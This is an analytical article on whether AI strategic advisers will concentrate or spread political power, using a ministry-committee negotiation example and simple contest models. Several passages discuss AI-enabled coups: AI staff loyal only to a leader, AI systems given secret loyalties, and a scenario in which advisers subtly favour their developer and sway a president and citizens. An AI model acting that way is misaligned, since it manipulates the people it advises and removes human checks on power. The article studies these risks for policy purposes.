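# Unequal access to AI strategic advisers and the concentration of power

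## What AI strategic advisers are and how access to them differs

An AI strategic adviser is an AI system that helps someone make political or organisational decisions by forecasting, planning, analysing other actors or recommending a course of action. Intelligence analysts, planning staffs and consultants have long done this work for governments and large companies, but they cost too much for most smaller institutions. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, can now do much of it for the price of the computing. Some people hope this will bring better strategy and faster government to institutions of every size, while others fear that most of the gains will go to whoever already has the best models, computing power and data.

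Suppose a ministry has drafted a law that requires AI companies to report serious incidents. The ministry and the parliamentary committee that has to approve the bill still disagree about inspections. The ministry wants a regulator to inspect powerful new models before release only when the minister asks, while the committee wants every such model inspected. They will negotiate the final text in six weeks. The ministry has 200 officials and years of confidential correspondence with AI companies, while the committee has five staff and a small research budget. Both intend to prepare with an AI strategic adviser.

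### Three tools

*Design sketches* (2026), by Forethought, a research organisation focused on the transition to advanced AI, outlines three tools that together cover most of what such an adviser would do. The tools are still designs, but Forethought thinks basic versions of the forecasting and scenario tools could already be built.

Forecasting on request starts from a question in ordinary language. Forethought calls this "ambient superforecasting", after superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. A committee clerk might ask whether AI companies will leave the country if inspection becomes compulsory. That question is too vague for an answer to be scored, so the system first rewrites it as several questions whose answers can be checked later, such as whether any of the five largest developers will hold back a new model from the national market for more than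 90 days in the year after the law takes effect. For each version, a model tuned for forecasting looks up a reference class, a set of comparable past cases that gives a starting rate. It then searches for differences in the present case, perhaps in the user's private files as well as in public sources, and produces a probability. For the clerk's question, the system could use GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, which draws on 375 language-model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026 to examine how often the companies delayed or withheld models in the EU and UK, and how far regulation was the cause. The clerk gets back the probabilities, an explanation, and a note on how the rewritten questions differ from the one she had in mind.

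Forethought rates current systems as comparable to strong human forecasters. It expects steady improvement because the outcomes of forecasting questions become known, so developers can score the predictions and train on the scores.

Automated scenario planning starts with a description of a situation and a proposed move, such as the committee's offer to limit compulsory inspection to the very largest models. The user fixes the details or leaves some of them open as variables. The system identifies the relevant actors (here the ministry, the companies, the regulator, and perhaps a neighbouring government with a laxer law) and simulates events step by step. At each step, a language model plays each actor and chooses its actions, while a "game master" model determines what happens as a result. The system runs the scenario hundreds of times and looks for patterns. It then reports the share of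 runs that ended in each outcome and the points where a small change led to a different outcome, and provides an interface for trying other moves.

This tool is much harder to check than a forecaster. Nobody can test a scenario about 2030 before 2030, and a systematic bias in the game master would distort every run. If the ministry gives way in 70% of the simulations, 70% is a good estimate of the real probability only to the extent that the game master's judgements are good. Forethought can offer only partial tests of those judgements, such as replaying historical episodes or comparing the output with near-term forecasts.

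The remaining tool does open-source intelligence (OSINT), the analysis of public information. It takes in a reported action or statement, such as the minister's announcement that industry supports inspection at the minister's request. An analysis engine compares the report with a database of facts about people and organisations and the system's earlier inferences about them, then draws new inferences. A summariser cuts the result to about a page on likely incentives and what the news implies about things nobody has stated openly. The committee might learn that most of the supportive companies are bidding for contracts with the same ministry, but not what those companies wrote to the minister in private. Forethought concedes that the analysis is often most valuable where information is most hidden, and that such a tool gives people a further reason to choose carefully what they reveal. Its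 best guess, which it does not hold with confidence, is that the tool would still do more good than harm.

### Availability, quality and quantity

Two institutions can both have an adviser and still be very unequally equipped. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2026) divides this inequality into differences in availability, quality and quantity. The paper is about AI agents, which are systems that pursue a goal through many steps with little supervision. The three tools above are fairly restrained agents.

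Availability has two layers. Structural availability means that a company offers the system in the user's country, the law permits its use and the necessary infrastructure exists. Accessibility means that the user can afford the system and operate it in a language they work in. The committee could lack either. Parliament's security rules might forbid staff to send draft clauses to a foreign company's servers, or the rules might allow it but none of the five staff know how to set up a scenario. Sharp and colleagues also distinguish between access to a model and access to a working agent. A system that forecasts on request combines a language model with a lot of software that rewrites questions, runs searches and scores the forecasts. A committee with a chatbot subscription and a ministry with a purpose-built forecasting system may therefore have different advisers even if both use the same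 model.

Quality covers core intelligence, speed, reliability, tool use and disposition, meaning the system's behavioural tendencies. Sharp and colleagues expect core intelligence and tool use to matter most for inequality, and they stress tool use because it determines whether an agent can act as well as advise. For a system that only advises, tool use matters because it determines which databases and live feeds the system can reach. The ministry's adviser can search the confidential correspondence, while the committee's is limited to public sources such as newspapers. Speed matters little in the first five weeks but a lot on the last evening, when a compromise text arrives at ten o'clock and one side can simulate the consequences before midnight. Disposition is easy to overlook, but a system inclined to agree with its user will be a poor critic of the committee chair's plan, however intelligent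 it is.

Quantity is the number of agents a user can run at once. Sharp and colleagues compare running many in parallel to directing a workforce rather than owning a better tool. The ministry could assign a separate agent to every clause, every committee member's voting record and every fallback position. But copies of one model tend to produce overlapping work. The research that Sharp and colleagues review finds that returns can then fall sharply, and that a varied group of weaker agents sometimes beats a single stronger one. Running more simulations also brings diminishing returns. If an outcome occurs in about half the runs, 100 runs estimate its frequency with a standard error of 5 percentage points, and 400 runs with one of 2.5. Quadrupling the spending therefore halves the random error, but it does not correct for a biased game master.

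Institutions with equally good advisers would still get different results, because they differ in the staff, data, authority and procedures that turn advice into decisions. A team of two hundred officials can check a forecast against what they know and rewrite a clause overnight, while a team of five may have to take the forecast on trust. Sharp and colleagues expect this kind of dependence to be hardest on users with few alternatives, who suffer more when the system is wrong or unavailable.

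### The ladder of access

Much of the difference in quality arises because frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, reach some users earlier than others. The access lag is the time between one actor's first use of a given level of capability and another actor's.

AI companies have the most access, because they use their own models first. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* sets out the order as research, then internal deployment (the company's own use), then external deployment. Acharya and Delaney point out in *The Hidden AI Frontier* that when OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it already had a model with gold-medal skill at the leading mathematics competition, which it would not release for months. In 2026 OpenAI described limited, monitored use inside the company of a general-purpose model that had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. Access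 may narrow further within a company, where one person or a small group can have exclusive use of a given level of capability.

Governments with early access come next. These are agencies that a company allows to use a model before its general release. In practice, this group overlaps with selected partners. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that OpenAI gives unrestricted versions of its models with strong hacking skills only to vetted security researchers, government partners and corporate partners. Similarly, according to *Behold Mythos!*, Anthropic first gave Claude Mythos 5 to selected partners, while paying customers got Claude Fable 5, which has extra safeguards.

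For political advice, that gap may be small. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two current versions are the same underlying model, and that Fable's additional safeguards concern cybersecurity and biology. A ministry with partner access would get an adviser with fewer restrictions on hacking questions, but probably no better judgement about a negotiation. The gap could be larger in the next generation. At the end of November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep pace, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. During such a pause, anyone inside the company who uses a newer model has a more capable adviser than any customer can buy.

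Paying customers have less access than the partners, and free users have the least. *Behold Mythos!* listed launch terms for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 that covered professional and enterprise subscriptions and metered access for developers, but it didn't mention a free plan. Sharp and colleagues expect this pattern to last, with basic systems available to nearly everyone and the most valuable uses reserved for those who pay.

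Users of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run on their own machines, have the lowest level of access. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured their lag by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached the best open-weight model's benchmark score. On December 3, 2026, the lag was 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and 177 days for the best American model, Amazon's Ergo. Epoch AI, a research group that uses a different index, found an average lag of four months over the early part of 2026. Both figures compare open-weight models with publicly available closed ones. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private, which would add to the lag. If a company uses a model internally for three months before selling it, a 93-day lag behind the public release is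 a lag of about six months behind the company itself.

The lower rungs are only roughly in order. Running an open-weight model still requires hardware. Krywko (2026) reports in *China's Kimi K3 and the rise of open-weight AI models* that Moonshot had to stop taking new subscribers three days after it unveiled the earlier Kimi K3, because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. But an institution that can find the hardware can adapt the model to its own files, keep those files on site and continue working if a supplier changes its terms. A committee with confidential drafts might reasonably prefer that to a newer model on someone else's servers.

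On every rung, users also differ in private data and in inference compute, the computing power spent on running a model as opposed to training it. Companies bill for inference by the token, a fragment of a word, and Anthropic charges $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written for Fable 5.2. At those prices, a scenario run that reads a million tokens and writes 200,000 would cost $16, and a batch of 300 runs would cost $4,800. The fast mode, which writes up to two and a half times as quickly, doubles the price. A ministry could order a standard batch every night for six weeks for about $200,000, while the committee might be able to afford one batch. Forethought itself warns that if spending more on inference keeps improving these tools' results, the rich may get richer.

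### Why power is relative

In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs define power as an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours, including when others resist, a definition they adapt from the sociologist Max Weber. Including resistance in the definition makes power relative, so the ministry's power over the inspection clause depends on how well the committee can oppose it.

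A formula that economists use to model contests shows the consequence. Let m be the strength of the ministry's preparation and c the strength of the committee's. The ministry's chance of getting its version of the clause is then m / (m + c). With m = 3 and c = 2, the ministry wins 60% of the time. If advisers make both sides three times as effective, the strengths become 9 and 6 and the chance is still 60%. If advisers triple the ministry's strength but only double the committee's, the strengths become 9 and 4 and the ministry's chance rises to 69%. The committee then loses more often even though it prepares twice as well as before. The numbers are invented, and the formula leaves out the committee's right to reject the bill outright, but the result requires only that one side's strength grow by a larger factor than the other's.

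Similarly, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) observes that explosive growth could widen the differences between countries' growth rates and shorten the time one country needs to outgrow another. A country half the size of its rival needs about 70 years to catch up if it grows at 2% a year and its rival at 1%. If both grew ten times as fast, at 20% and 10%, it would need about eight. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (2025) argues that even when many actors can analyse the same public knowledge, the benefits go to those most able to act on it, which in the paper's economic setting means those with the most capital.

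Power concentration means that fewer actors hold a growing share of the ability to decide collective outcomes, under weaker checks. It is separate from welfare, or how well people's lives go, but discussions often merge the two. For example, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the views of 272 experts, lists "power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits" as one risk. In the example of the bill, the ministry's adviser may find three loopholes, so that citizens get a better law even though their representatives had less say in it. The harm from the weaker committee appears only later, if a minister wants something harmful and nobody can stop it. Or both sides may trust the same overconfident forecast, which makes the law worse without changing the balance of power between them.

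Showing that power would shift is therefore not enough to show that a disaster would follow. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) asks anyone who predicts such a disaster to explain how the added influence becomes harmful and why the available means of correction fail. Stead and Hobbs include similar conditions in their definition of extreme power concentration. AI must enable one actor or a small group to gain power, that power must severely disempower a majority of people, and the arrangement must become so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. They list unequal access to advanced models among the ways the first condition could be met. A ministry with better odds on one clause of a bill is still far from meeting the other two conditions, because parliament can reject the bill and voters can replace the government.

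## The case that strategic advisers will concentrate power

Anyone who expects advisers to concentrate power has to explain how an advantage as small as better odds on one clause grows, and why nobody corrects it. The argument has four premises:

1. Better advice wins contests.
2. The best advice goes first to those who already have the best models, the most computing power and the most useful data.
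3. Early wins buy more of all three.
4. Existing checks are too slow to correct the imbalance.

Any one of these premises can fail even if the others hold. A company might have by far the best adviser and still lose because advice has very little effect on who wins, or a government might win ten contests in a row and then lose power in an election.

The argument draws largely on Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), in which Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar assess the risk that a small group uses AI to take over a state. They focus on AI that surpasses the best human experts, which they judged in April 2025 to be far beyond the capabilities of the time. The four premises don't require a coup, though, and they apply in a weaker form to the ministry and the committee.

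### Premise 1: better advice wins contests

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar list strategic planning among dangerous AI capabilities, alongside weapons development, hacking and persuasion. They include it because good planning makes an actor's other resources more effective. Someone with superhuman advice could campaign better, choose better deals and allies, and work out how to turn a lead in AI into political power. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has raised a similar worry, which UIC Law Library's *Navigating the Anthropic CEO's Technological Adolescence* lists as "Virtual Bismarck", after the Prussian statesman.

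Tom Davidson expects unequal access to AI strategic advisers to matter most when a head of government tries to escape the control of courts and legislatures (AXRP podcast interview, *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, August 2025). The two sides usually manoeuvre against each other for years, he says, and a leader who has powerful AI and can deny it to opponents would have an advantage throughout.

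But force and legitimacy often matter more than cleverness. The committee's main asset is its legal right to reject the bill, and no adviser can take that away. Davidson himself says that an outsider's AI could analyse and recommend but would lack the formal authority to act. Even rulers backed by force need cooperation. He cites a military government in Ghana that became so unpopular across society that it handed power back. Asked whether exclusive access to a superior adviser would be enough to take over a state, he calls it "a lot less clear" than a takeover by a leader whom AI personnel obey directly.

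Better advice may also stop helping beyond some point. Even a genius can't beat a competent player at noughts and crosses, and some political contests are a little like this. Once both sides know which compromise the legislature will pass, further analysis won't find a better one. Most of politics is far more complicated, so the limit could be high, but nobody has shown where it is. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar concede that they don't know how large an advantage AI will have over humans in strategy, forecasting and persuasion. They recommend precautions because they think a dangerous advantage is likely enough to justify them.

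There is also some reason to expect superhuman planning to come later than other skills. Davidson points out that developers have few clear results to train on, because a political strategy plays out over a long time in a complicated society, whereas a computer can check a program or a calculation immediately.

The premise is most plausible when the parties have similar authority, as in a negotiation over the wording of a clause, and least plausible when one side can refuse.

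### Premise 2: the best advice goes first to those with models, computing power and data

Scaling laws are the observed patterns by which AI models improve as developers use more computing power and data. *All Watched Over* (2026) contrasts the resulting growth in data centres with the 1970s, when computers were becoming smaller and more widely distributed. It warns that concentration of power could be the "default path" if only a few parties can afford the largest systems.

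Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe in more detail how exclusive access could come about. They expect fewer projects to build frontier models, and fewer people within each project to have full use of them.

They give three reasons for expecting fewer projects. The first is that training is becoming too expensive for most developers. One estimate put the cost of the largest training run at over $1 billion by the start of 2027, and by April 2025 only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever led the ranking on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. The second is that AI could speed up AI research, allowing the first project to automate its research to pull away from the others. Davidson estimates a 40% chance that, in the four months after full automation, better software alone would bring as much progress as three years at recent rates. The third is that a government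 might merge the projects into one to keep powerful models away from terrorists and rival states. A US congressional commission has called for a "Manhattan Project" for AI. Whoever leads could then prolong the lead by buying more chips or lobbying for restrictions on competitors.

Many employees at AI companies can currently use unreleased models, often with few safeguards. As models become more dangerous, companies will probably restrict this access. A chief executive could demand an exemption, citing productivity, and a head of state could demand one, citing national security. If AI systems take over the research, companies will also no longer need to give hundreds of researchers access. The few people who still have access could direct more computing power to their own projects, and outsiders might not know how capable the newest models are.

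Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos partly tested this account. Anthropic first limited the model to its own staff, a small set of customers, and partners such as Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase, which used it to find weaknesses in important software. *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, approved of the caution but objected that one private company was deciding, by its own criteria, who could use a strategically important technology. It also predicted that rivals would catch up. The exclusivity lasted only months, because Anthropic itself began selling Claude Fable 5.

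The best objection to this premise is that several companies compete. Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* that the market for AI models lacks the features that would let one firm take it over. Although training the world's best model is enormously expensive, training an equally good one six months later is cheap. They also doubt that a large user base still gives a company a decisive advantage. Companies now improve their models mainly through reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems with checkable answers. Progress therefore depends much more on how well engineers build the practice environments than on how much data the company collects from its users.

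Figures in the coup report partly support them. Each year, the cost of developing a frontier model was rising by a factor of 2.5, while the computing needed to reach any given level of performance was falling by a factor of three. If the leading model costs $1 billion today and the price of computing stays the same, a follower could match it in a year for about $330 million, but by then the leader would be spending $2.5 billion on its next model. The leader stays ahead, but has to spend far more than everyone else to do so.

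Much of the disagreement is therefore about how much a lead of a few months matters. In Davidson's scenario, three years of progress happen in four months. At that pace, the 93-day lag of the best open-weight model would equal about 2.3 years of progress at the old rate. Followers might also find it harder to catch up if the improvements came from automated research that the leader kept secret. If research speeds up only modestly, Goldstein and Salib have the stronger argument.

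Competition among companies would not equalise access to advice. Goldstein and Salib set aside the markets for chips and cloud computing, which determine how much inference a buyer can afford. Their argument about data covers only training data, but an adviser's user also benefits from private files that no competitor can copy. Even when two companies compete, the chief executive of either can have a better adviser than the staff, the board or the public.

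### Premise 3: early wins buy more

Forethought concedes that the rich may get richer if its tools keep improving with more inference compute. Those who can afford the strongest foresight could use it to outmanoeuvre or manipulate everyone else. Forethought also expects the main early users to be governments, companies and other organisations, because the tools may take time to learn and require large inference budgets. Ordinary people would at first benefit mostly indirectly, for example through better news reports.

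Private information adds to the advantage, and the side that wins a negotiation can gain more of it. If the ministry secures the right to decide which models the regulator inspects, it may also receive the inspection reports. The ministry's adviser can then search those reports before the next negotiation, while the committee's adviser can't.

Still, giving resources to winners doesn't by itself increase the stronger side's expected share. Suppose the ministry starts with three units of resources and the committee with two, and the winner of each contest gains one more. If each side's chance of winning equals its share of the resources, the ministry gains an average of 0.6 units per contest and the committee gains 0.4, so the ministry's expected share stays at 60% however many contests they fight. Early luck could move its actual share far from 60% in either direction.

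The result changes if the stronger side's chance of winning exceeds its share of the resources. If each side's chance is proportional to the square of its resources, the ministry starts with odds of nine to four, or a 69% chance. If each side then receives its average gain from every contest, the ministry holds about 73% of the resources after ten contests and has an 88% chance of winning the next. If the chances depend on the square roots instead, the gap between the two sides' shares slowly closes.

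Forethought is right to make its warning conditional, because in this simple model the rich get richer only if doubling an actor's resources more than doubles its odds of winning. Spending more on inference might have that effect if a longer search found a decisive move that everyone else had missed. It probably won't if the extra money mostly buys more runs of the same simulation, since those bring diminishing returns.

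Rivals can also notice that one party is gaining power and combine against it. In the earlier case, advisers raised the ministry's strength to nine and the committee's to four, giving the ministry a 69% chance of winning. If a regulator with a strength of four joins the committee, that chance falls to 53%. The more often the ministry wins, the more reason others have to join. But it takes time to recognise the threat, agree on a response and act, and rivals have to do so while they are still strong enough to affect the outcome.

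### Premise 4: existing checks are too slow

Elections come years apart, and court cases and legislation can take just as long. Rose Hadshar's *Extreme power concentration*, written for the career advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, warns that AI progress could become so fast that elections have little influence on events. The people with the best AI and the most computing power might then be the only ones who understand what is happening in time to act on it.

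Secrecy makes the delay worse, because a legislature can't respond to a capability it hasn't heard of. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar noted in April 2025 that companies didn't have to publish the capabilities of models they used only internally. Amodei has since written that transparency laws, export controls on chips and the collection of data on AI's labour effects are "not enough", though they had seemed like all that was possible. He was writing about AI's risks in general, with cybersecurity as his main example, so his remark is only indirect evidence about the balance of power.

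How much speed matters depends on the kind of check. An election or a court case usually corrects an abuse after it has happened, and fast-moving events can make the correction worthless. A veto works in advance, so the ministry's bill doesn't become law until parliament approves it, however quickly the ministry's adviser can draft amendments. But parliament may give up its veto if delay becomes too harmful, perhaps by letting the minister act by decree during a crisis. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar expect scrutiny to weaken during crises.

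Hadshar also acknowledges that the ordinary political response might be enough to prevent extreme concentration of power. Voters, the press, civil society and most of today's powerful people stand to lose from it, and they will try hard to keep their influence if they can tell what is going on. This is a serious objection to the premise, but it depends on people finding out in time.

### Losing the people who could refuse

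Even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers to carry out their decisions. These people can delay an unlawful order, expose it or refuse to follow it, and Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar regard such resistance as one of the most important checks on power in history. If a leader replaced human subordinates with AI systems that obeyed only the leader, this check would disappear. Cheap AI labour would also let governments make full use of legal powers that they now leave partly unused for lack of staff, and they could use those powers selectively against opponents.

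Suppose an unlawful order needs the cooperation of ten officials, each of whom has a 10% chance of refusing or exposing it. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten go along is 35%, compared with 81% for two officials. Real officials influence one another, so the true figures would differ, but involving more people usually makes refusal or exposure more likely. Ten copies of one AI model would offer much less protection than ten people, because they would tend to obey or refuse together.

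This argument doesn't depend on anyone having better advice. If the ministry and the committee had identical advisers, a minister who had replaced all 200 officials with obedient AI would still meet no resistance inside the ministry. If the minister kept the officials but had a far better adviser, the officials could still refuse to carry out an unlawful plan. Davidson says in the interview that AI personnel loyal to a leader could be enough for a takeover even if the leader had no special access to strategic AI. Unequal advice and obedient AI staff can reinforce each other, since a leader might use better advice to win support for replacing officials, but evidence that one concentrates power is not evidence that the other does.

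AI systems might also refuse unlawful orders. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar don't expect them to be slavishly loyal by default, because there will be pressure to make them follow the law. A system that reliably rejected unlawful orders could even be a firmer check than an official who is afraid of losing their job. But leaders may influence how developers train the systems, and someone could give them secret loyalties. The law itself may be unclear, especially in a constitutional crisis where authorities disagree about what it requires. Human officials also resist orders that are lawful but plainly wrong, and a system trained only to follow the law might not. In one of the scenarios Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar invented, managers reject engineers' calls for more ethical constraints, saying they would reduce productivity, and the finished system carries out any legal instruction.

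### Hadshar's wider account

Hadshar, writing for 80,000 Hours, treats unequal advice as one part of a larger change that begins with automation. As AI replaces workers, more income goes to the owners of capital, and small groups can do things that used to take enormous workforces. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs about 1.5 million. Their leaders had to persuade all those people that the work was at least acceptable, but a group with an AI workforce would not have to.

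Hadshar describes three ways this could turn into political power. Someone could use AI to seize control of existing institutions. Economic forces could make those institutions matter less, for instance if a government drew most of its revenue from AI companies and so had less financial reason to keep its citizens healthy and productive. Or people could lose the ability to understand events and act together in their own interests, which she calls epistemic interference. She thinks these developments could reinforce one another, and reports that experts disagree about which matters most. Epistemic interference is the least studied of the three.

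People may come to depend on AI advice that subtly favours the company that built the system, either because the company trained it to or because nobody thought carefully about the effects of its training. In Hadshar's fictional scenario, a US president proposes to block a merger between two AI companies. Models running on one company's technology predict economic collapse if the merger fails, and the proposal is quietly dropped. Most citizens consult advisers built by one of the two companies, whose advice also favours the merger. Everyone in the scenario has an adviser, so wider access alone would not have solved the problem. Unlike the four premises, this argument does not assume that an adviser serves its user.

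Hadshar considers extreme concentration far from certain. There may be little room to improve at persuasion or AI research, and automating research may speed it up only a little. Would-be autocrats may also hesitate to rely on AI that could turn against them. If progress came to depend less on expensive training and more on inference, she adds, there might be more frontier companies, and equally powerful AI might reach more people. This seems to conflict with Forethought's warning about inference compute, but both could be right. More suppliers would make it easier for the committee to escape a biased adviser, but a ministry with a hundred times the budget could still buy a hundred times as much inference from any of them.

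## The case that strategic advisers will spread power

Powerful people already have good advisers. A minister can call on officials, intelligence agencies and consultants, and a large company has lawyers, lobbyists and a strategy department. Groups that could never afford such help, such as a tenants' association, a local newspaper or a committee with five staff, should therefore gain the most from cheap AI advice.

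Forethought argues that cheap automated analysis of open-source intelligence, even if far from perfect, would narrow the gap between how well large organisations and the rest of society understand events. It takes an analyst or an investigative journalist a lot of time to work out the motives behind a public statement, so most news coverage leaves them out, while large organisations and state intelligence agencies can pay for the analysis. Forethought also thinks a forecasting tool could improve on the intuition and commentators that most people now rely on for their view of the future, even if it didn't match the best human forecasters. Sharp and colleagues add that widely available agents could draft policy proposals and manage campaigns for grassroots groups.

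This would level a political contest if an adviser works like extra staff, but not if it makes each side's existing staff more productive in the same proportion. In the earlier contest, the ministry has a strength of three, the committee has two, and the ministry wins 60% of the time. If an adviser adds two units to each side, the strengths become five and four, and the ministry's chance falls to 56%. If it multiplies both strengths by the same factor, the chance stays at 60%.

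Even when advisers work like extra staff, the committee gains on the ministry only if the ministry adds less than one and a half times the strength that the committee adds. The ministry can easily outspend the committee by more than that. The levelling argument therefore also depends on large differences in spending producing only small differences in strength. Sharp and colleagues think this could happen for many basic uses, because a cheap service may be good enough once the gains from better models shrink.

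### When everyone sees the same analysis

Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. This matters in politics because people often oppose a powerful actor only if they expect others to join them.

Suppose a late draft of the bill lets the minister exempt a company from inspection "in the national interest". Several committee members privately suspect that the clause is meant for one company, but nobody objects because each worries about being the only one to do so. If they have all read the same one-page analysis of who would benefit, and know that their colleagues and the press have read it too, objecting becomes much safer, even if the analysis contains nothing they hadn't already guessed.

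Forethought expects that wide access to similar analyses will make it much harder to manipulate public narratives or exploit other people's ignorance. It suggests a browser extension that would let readers click on a claim and see what public sources imply about it. It also suggests a tool for settling controversies. If a company blames a foreign state for a security breach and its competitors blame an insider, for example, the tool would give a probability for each explanation, show the evidence, and let readers enter their own starting assumptions.

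Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* extends the argument to seizures of power. Takeovers typically need secrecy because they go against too many people's wishes to succeed openly, so a better-informed society should be harder to take over. This responds to the worry that existing checks are too slow, since noticing the danger earlier would give voters, courts and legislatures longer to react. But Forethought concedes in a footnote that better information won't stop a sudden takeover that uses advanced military technology. It expects better information to matter more when someone gradually weakens the checks on their power.

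Gradual erosion often happens in public, though. A government with a parliamentary majority can pass a law that weakens the courts while newspapers explain what the law does. Exposure helps only if enough people object and can still act on their objection. It also helps least where governments are most secretive. Forethought thinks civil society could monitor government use of AI through procurement records, published orders and freedom of information requests, but it acknowledges that this may be particularly hard in classified areas, which may matter most.

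The analysis also has to be shared and trusted. If every party uses an adviser that suits its own views, people will have many private analyses but little common knowledge. If everyone uses the same adviser, they may all make the same mistake or absorb a bias that favours the company that built it, as in Hadshar's story about the merger. Forethought regards trust as the central challenge, and wants developers to earn it by publishing where their tools perform well and badly. Developers can do this more easily for forecasts than for claims about a politician's motives, which may never be confirmed or refuted.

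### Cheaper bargaining

People who understand what is happening to them may still be unable to organise. Séb Krier's *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* suggests that AI agents could do the organising. Krier leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity. He starts from the economist Ronald Coase's argument that if bargaining were cheap and easy, a polluter and a neighbour could reach a private deal without regulation. In practice, the two sides have to find each other, agree on terms and enforce them. The transaction costs of doing this often exceed the benefit of a deal, and Krier thinks this is why societies fall back on blunt government rules.

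He imagines that everyone will have a personal advocate, an AI agent that knows its user's preferences and negotiates with other agents. A delivery company's agent might learn that a family with an asthmatic child wants a high price for letting diesel trucks down their street. It could pay the family and their neighbours or choose another route. A billionaire who wanted to close a public beach for a party would have to make an open, auditable offer to everyone who would lose access.

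Krier's example of a factory bears most directly on power. The factory wants to increase its emissions, and the agents of 10,000 residents immediately form a coalition and name a collective price. This might change the result. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that the extra emissions are worth $3 million to the factory and do $500 of harm to each resident, or $5 million in total. If organising costs each resident $600 in time and legal fees, it isn't worth doing, and the factory goes ahead. If agents reduce that cost to $1, the residents can hold out for at least $5 million, which the factory won't pay.

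Obadia (2026), in a research programme for the British funding agency ARIA, also expects AI agents to cut transaction costs sharply. *The Coasean Singularity?*, a chapter by economists on agents in digital markets, finds that much will depend on whether agents work within one platform or across several. For instance, an agent supplied by a shopping site may not bargain very hard against it.

Even when bargaining is easy, who ends up richer depends on who starts with which rights. In the factory example, the residents could refuse because they had a right to clean air. If the factory had a right to pollute, they would have to pay it at least $3 million to stop, or $300 each. Either way there would be no extra pollution, but under the second rule the factory ends up $3 million richer, and some residents may not have $300 to spare. Krier accepts this. He says a poor farmer might sell pollution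 rights cheaply because he needs the cash, and that the choice of starting rights is a constitutional one. For community decisions, he would give each person an equal vote instead of letting the highest bidder win, and he would subsidise agents for people who couldn't afford them.

A harder problem, which the economist Daron Acemoglu discusses in his work on the political Coase theorem, is that people with political power can't credibly promise not to abuse it later, because nobody stands above them to enforce the promise. Suppose the committee gives up compulsory inspection in return for the minister's promise of frequent inspections. The minister can break that promise once the bill has passed, however well the committee's agent negotiated. Krier calls this a tricky challenge and hopes that public records of every deal and automated auditing of government would increase the consequences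 of breaking a promise. They might, but somebody still has to punish the minister, and the people most in need of protection may be the least able to do it.

A reader of the essay also objected that some transaction costs are useful because people show how much they care by bearing them. A legislator who receives 1,000 handwritten letters about a bill can judge from the effort how strongly people feel about it. The legislator would learn much less from a million letters written by AI agents, and Sharp and colleagues warn that well-resourced actors could use agents to overwhelm public consultations. Krier's proposal looks strongest for disputes between private parties in a country whose courts already enforce contracts, and weaker for disputes with the government.

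### How fast prices fall

Cheap advice spreads power only if it arrives soon enough and is good enough. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) measured the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. That cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, cost about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, a newer OpenAI model could match that score for $0.0004 a question. The cost falls fastest just after a model first reaches a new level of performance, at a rate of 75-fold a year, and the rate slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later.

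These figures are for benchmark questions with definite answers, and the rate of decline varies widely between tests. *The Price of Progress (2025)* cites an estimate that the cost of solving problems fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark but only 3.2-fold on another. Roodman and Bye call benchmarks an imperfect proxy for market costs. One of their readers pointed out that open-ended work also involves retries and a person who checks the result, and that these costs probably fall more slowly. Political advice is open-ended work, and the committee's five staff would still have to read the forecasts.

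If scenario planning followed the benchmark trend, the $4,800 batch of 300 runs in the earlier example would cost about $370 a year later. The committee could then run a batch every night for six weeks for roughly $15,500. But by then the ministry would probably be using a better model. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, tracked prices per token instead of prices for a given level of performance. Prices per token halved every 1.1 years for the cheapest class of models and every 1.55 years for the middle class, but showed no steady decline for flagship models. Because the best current advice stays expensive while last year's gets much cheaper, the committee becomes far better informed than it was but may be no closer to the ministry.

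### How far behind open-weight models are

Institutions that can't or don't want to depend on a foreign supplier will look to open-weight models. Estimates of how far these models lag behind closed ones differ partly because they measure different things.

Raschka's 93-day lag for Kimi K3.1 Pro comes from an index that combines many tests to put models from different years on one scale. The lag was 64 days when the model's weights came out on November 4, and it grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. Other leading releases started between 71 days behind (Llama 3.1 405B) and 175 days behind (Amazon's Ergo), with no obvious trend towards zero. The four-month average lag on Epoch AI's general index corresponds to a score difference about as large as that between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

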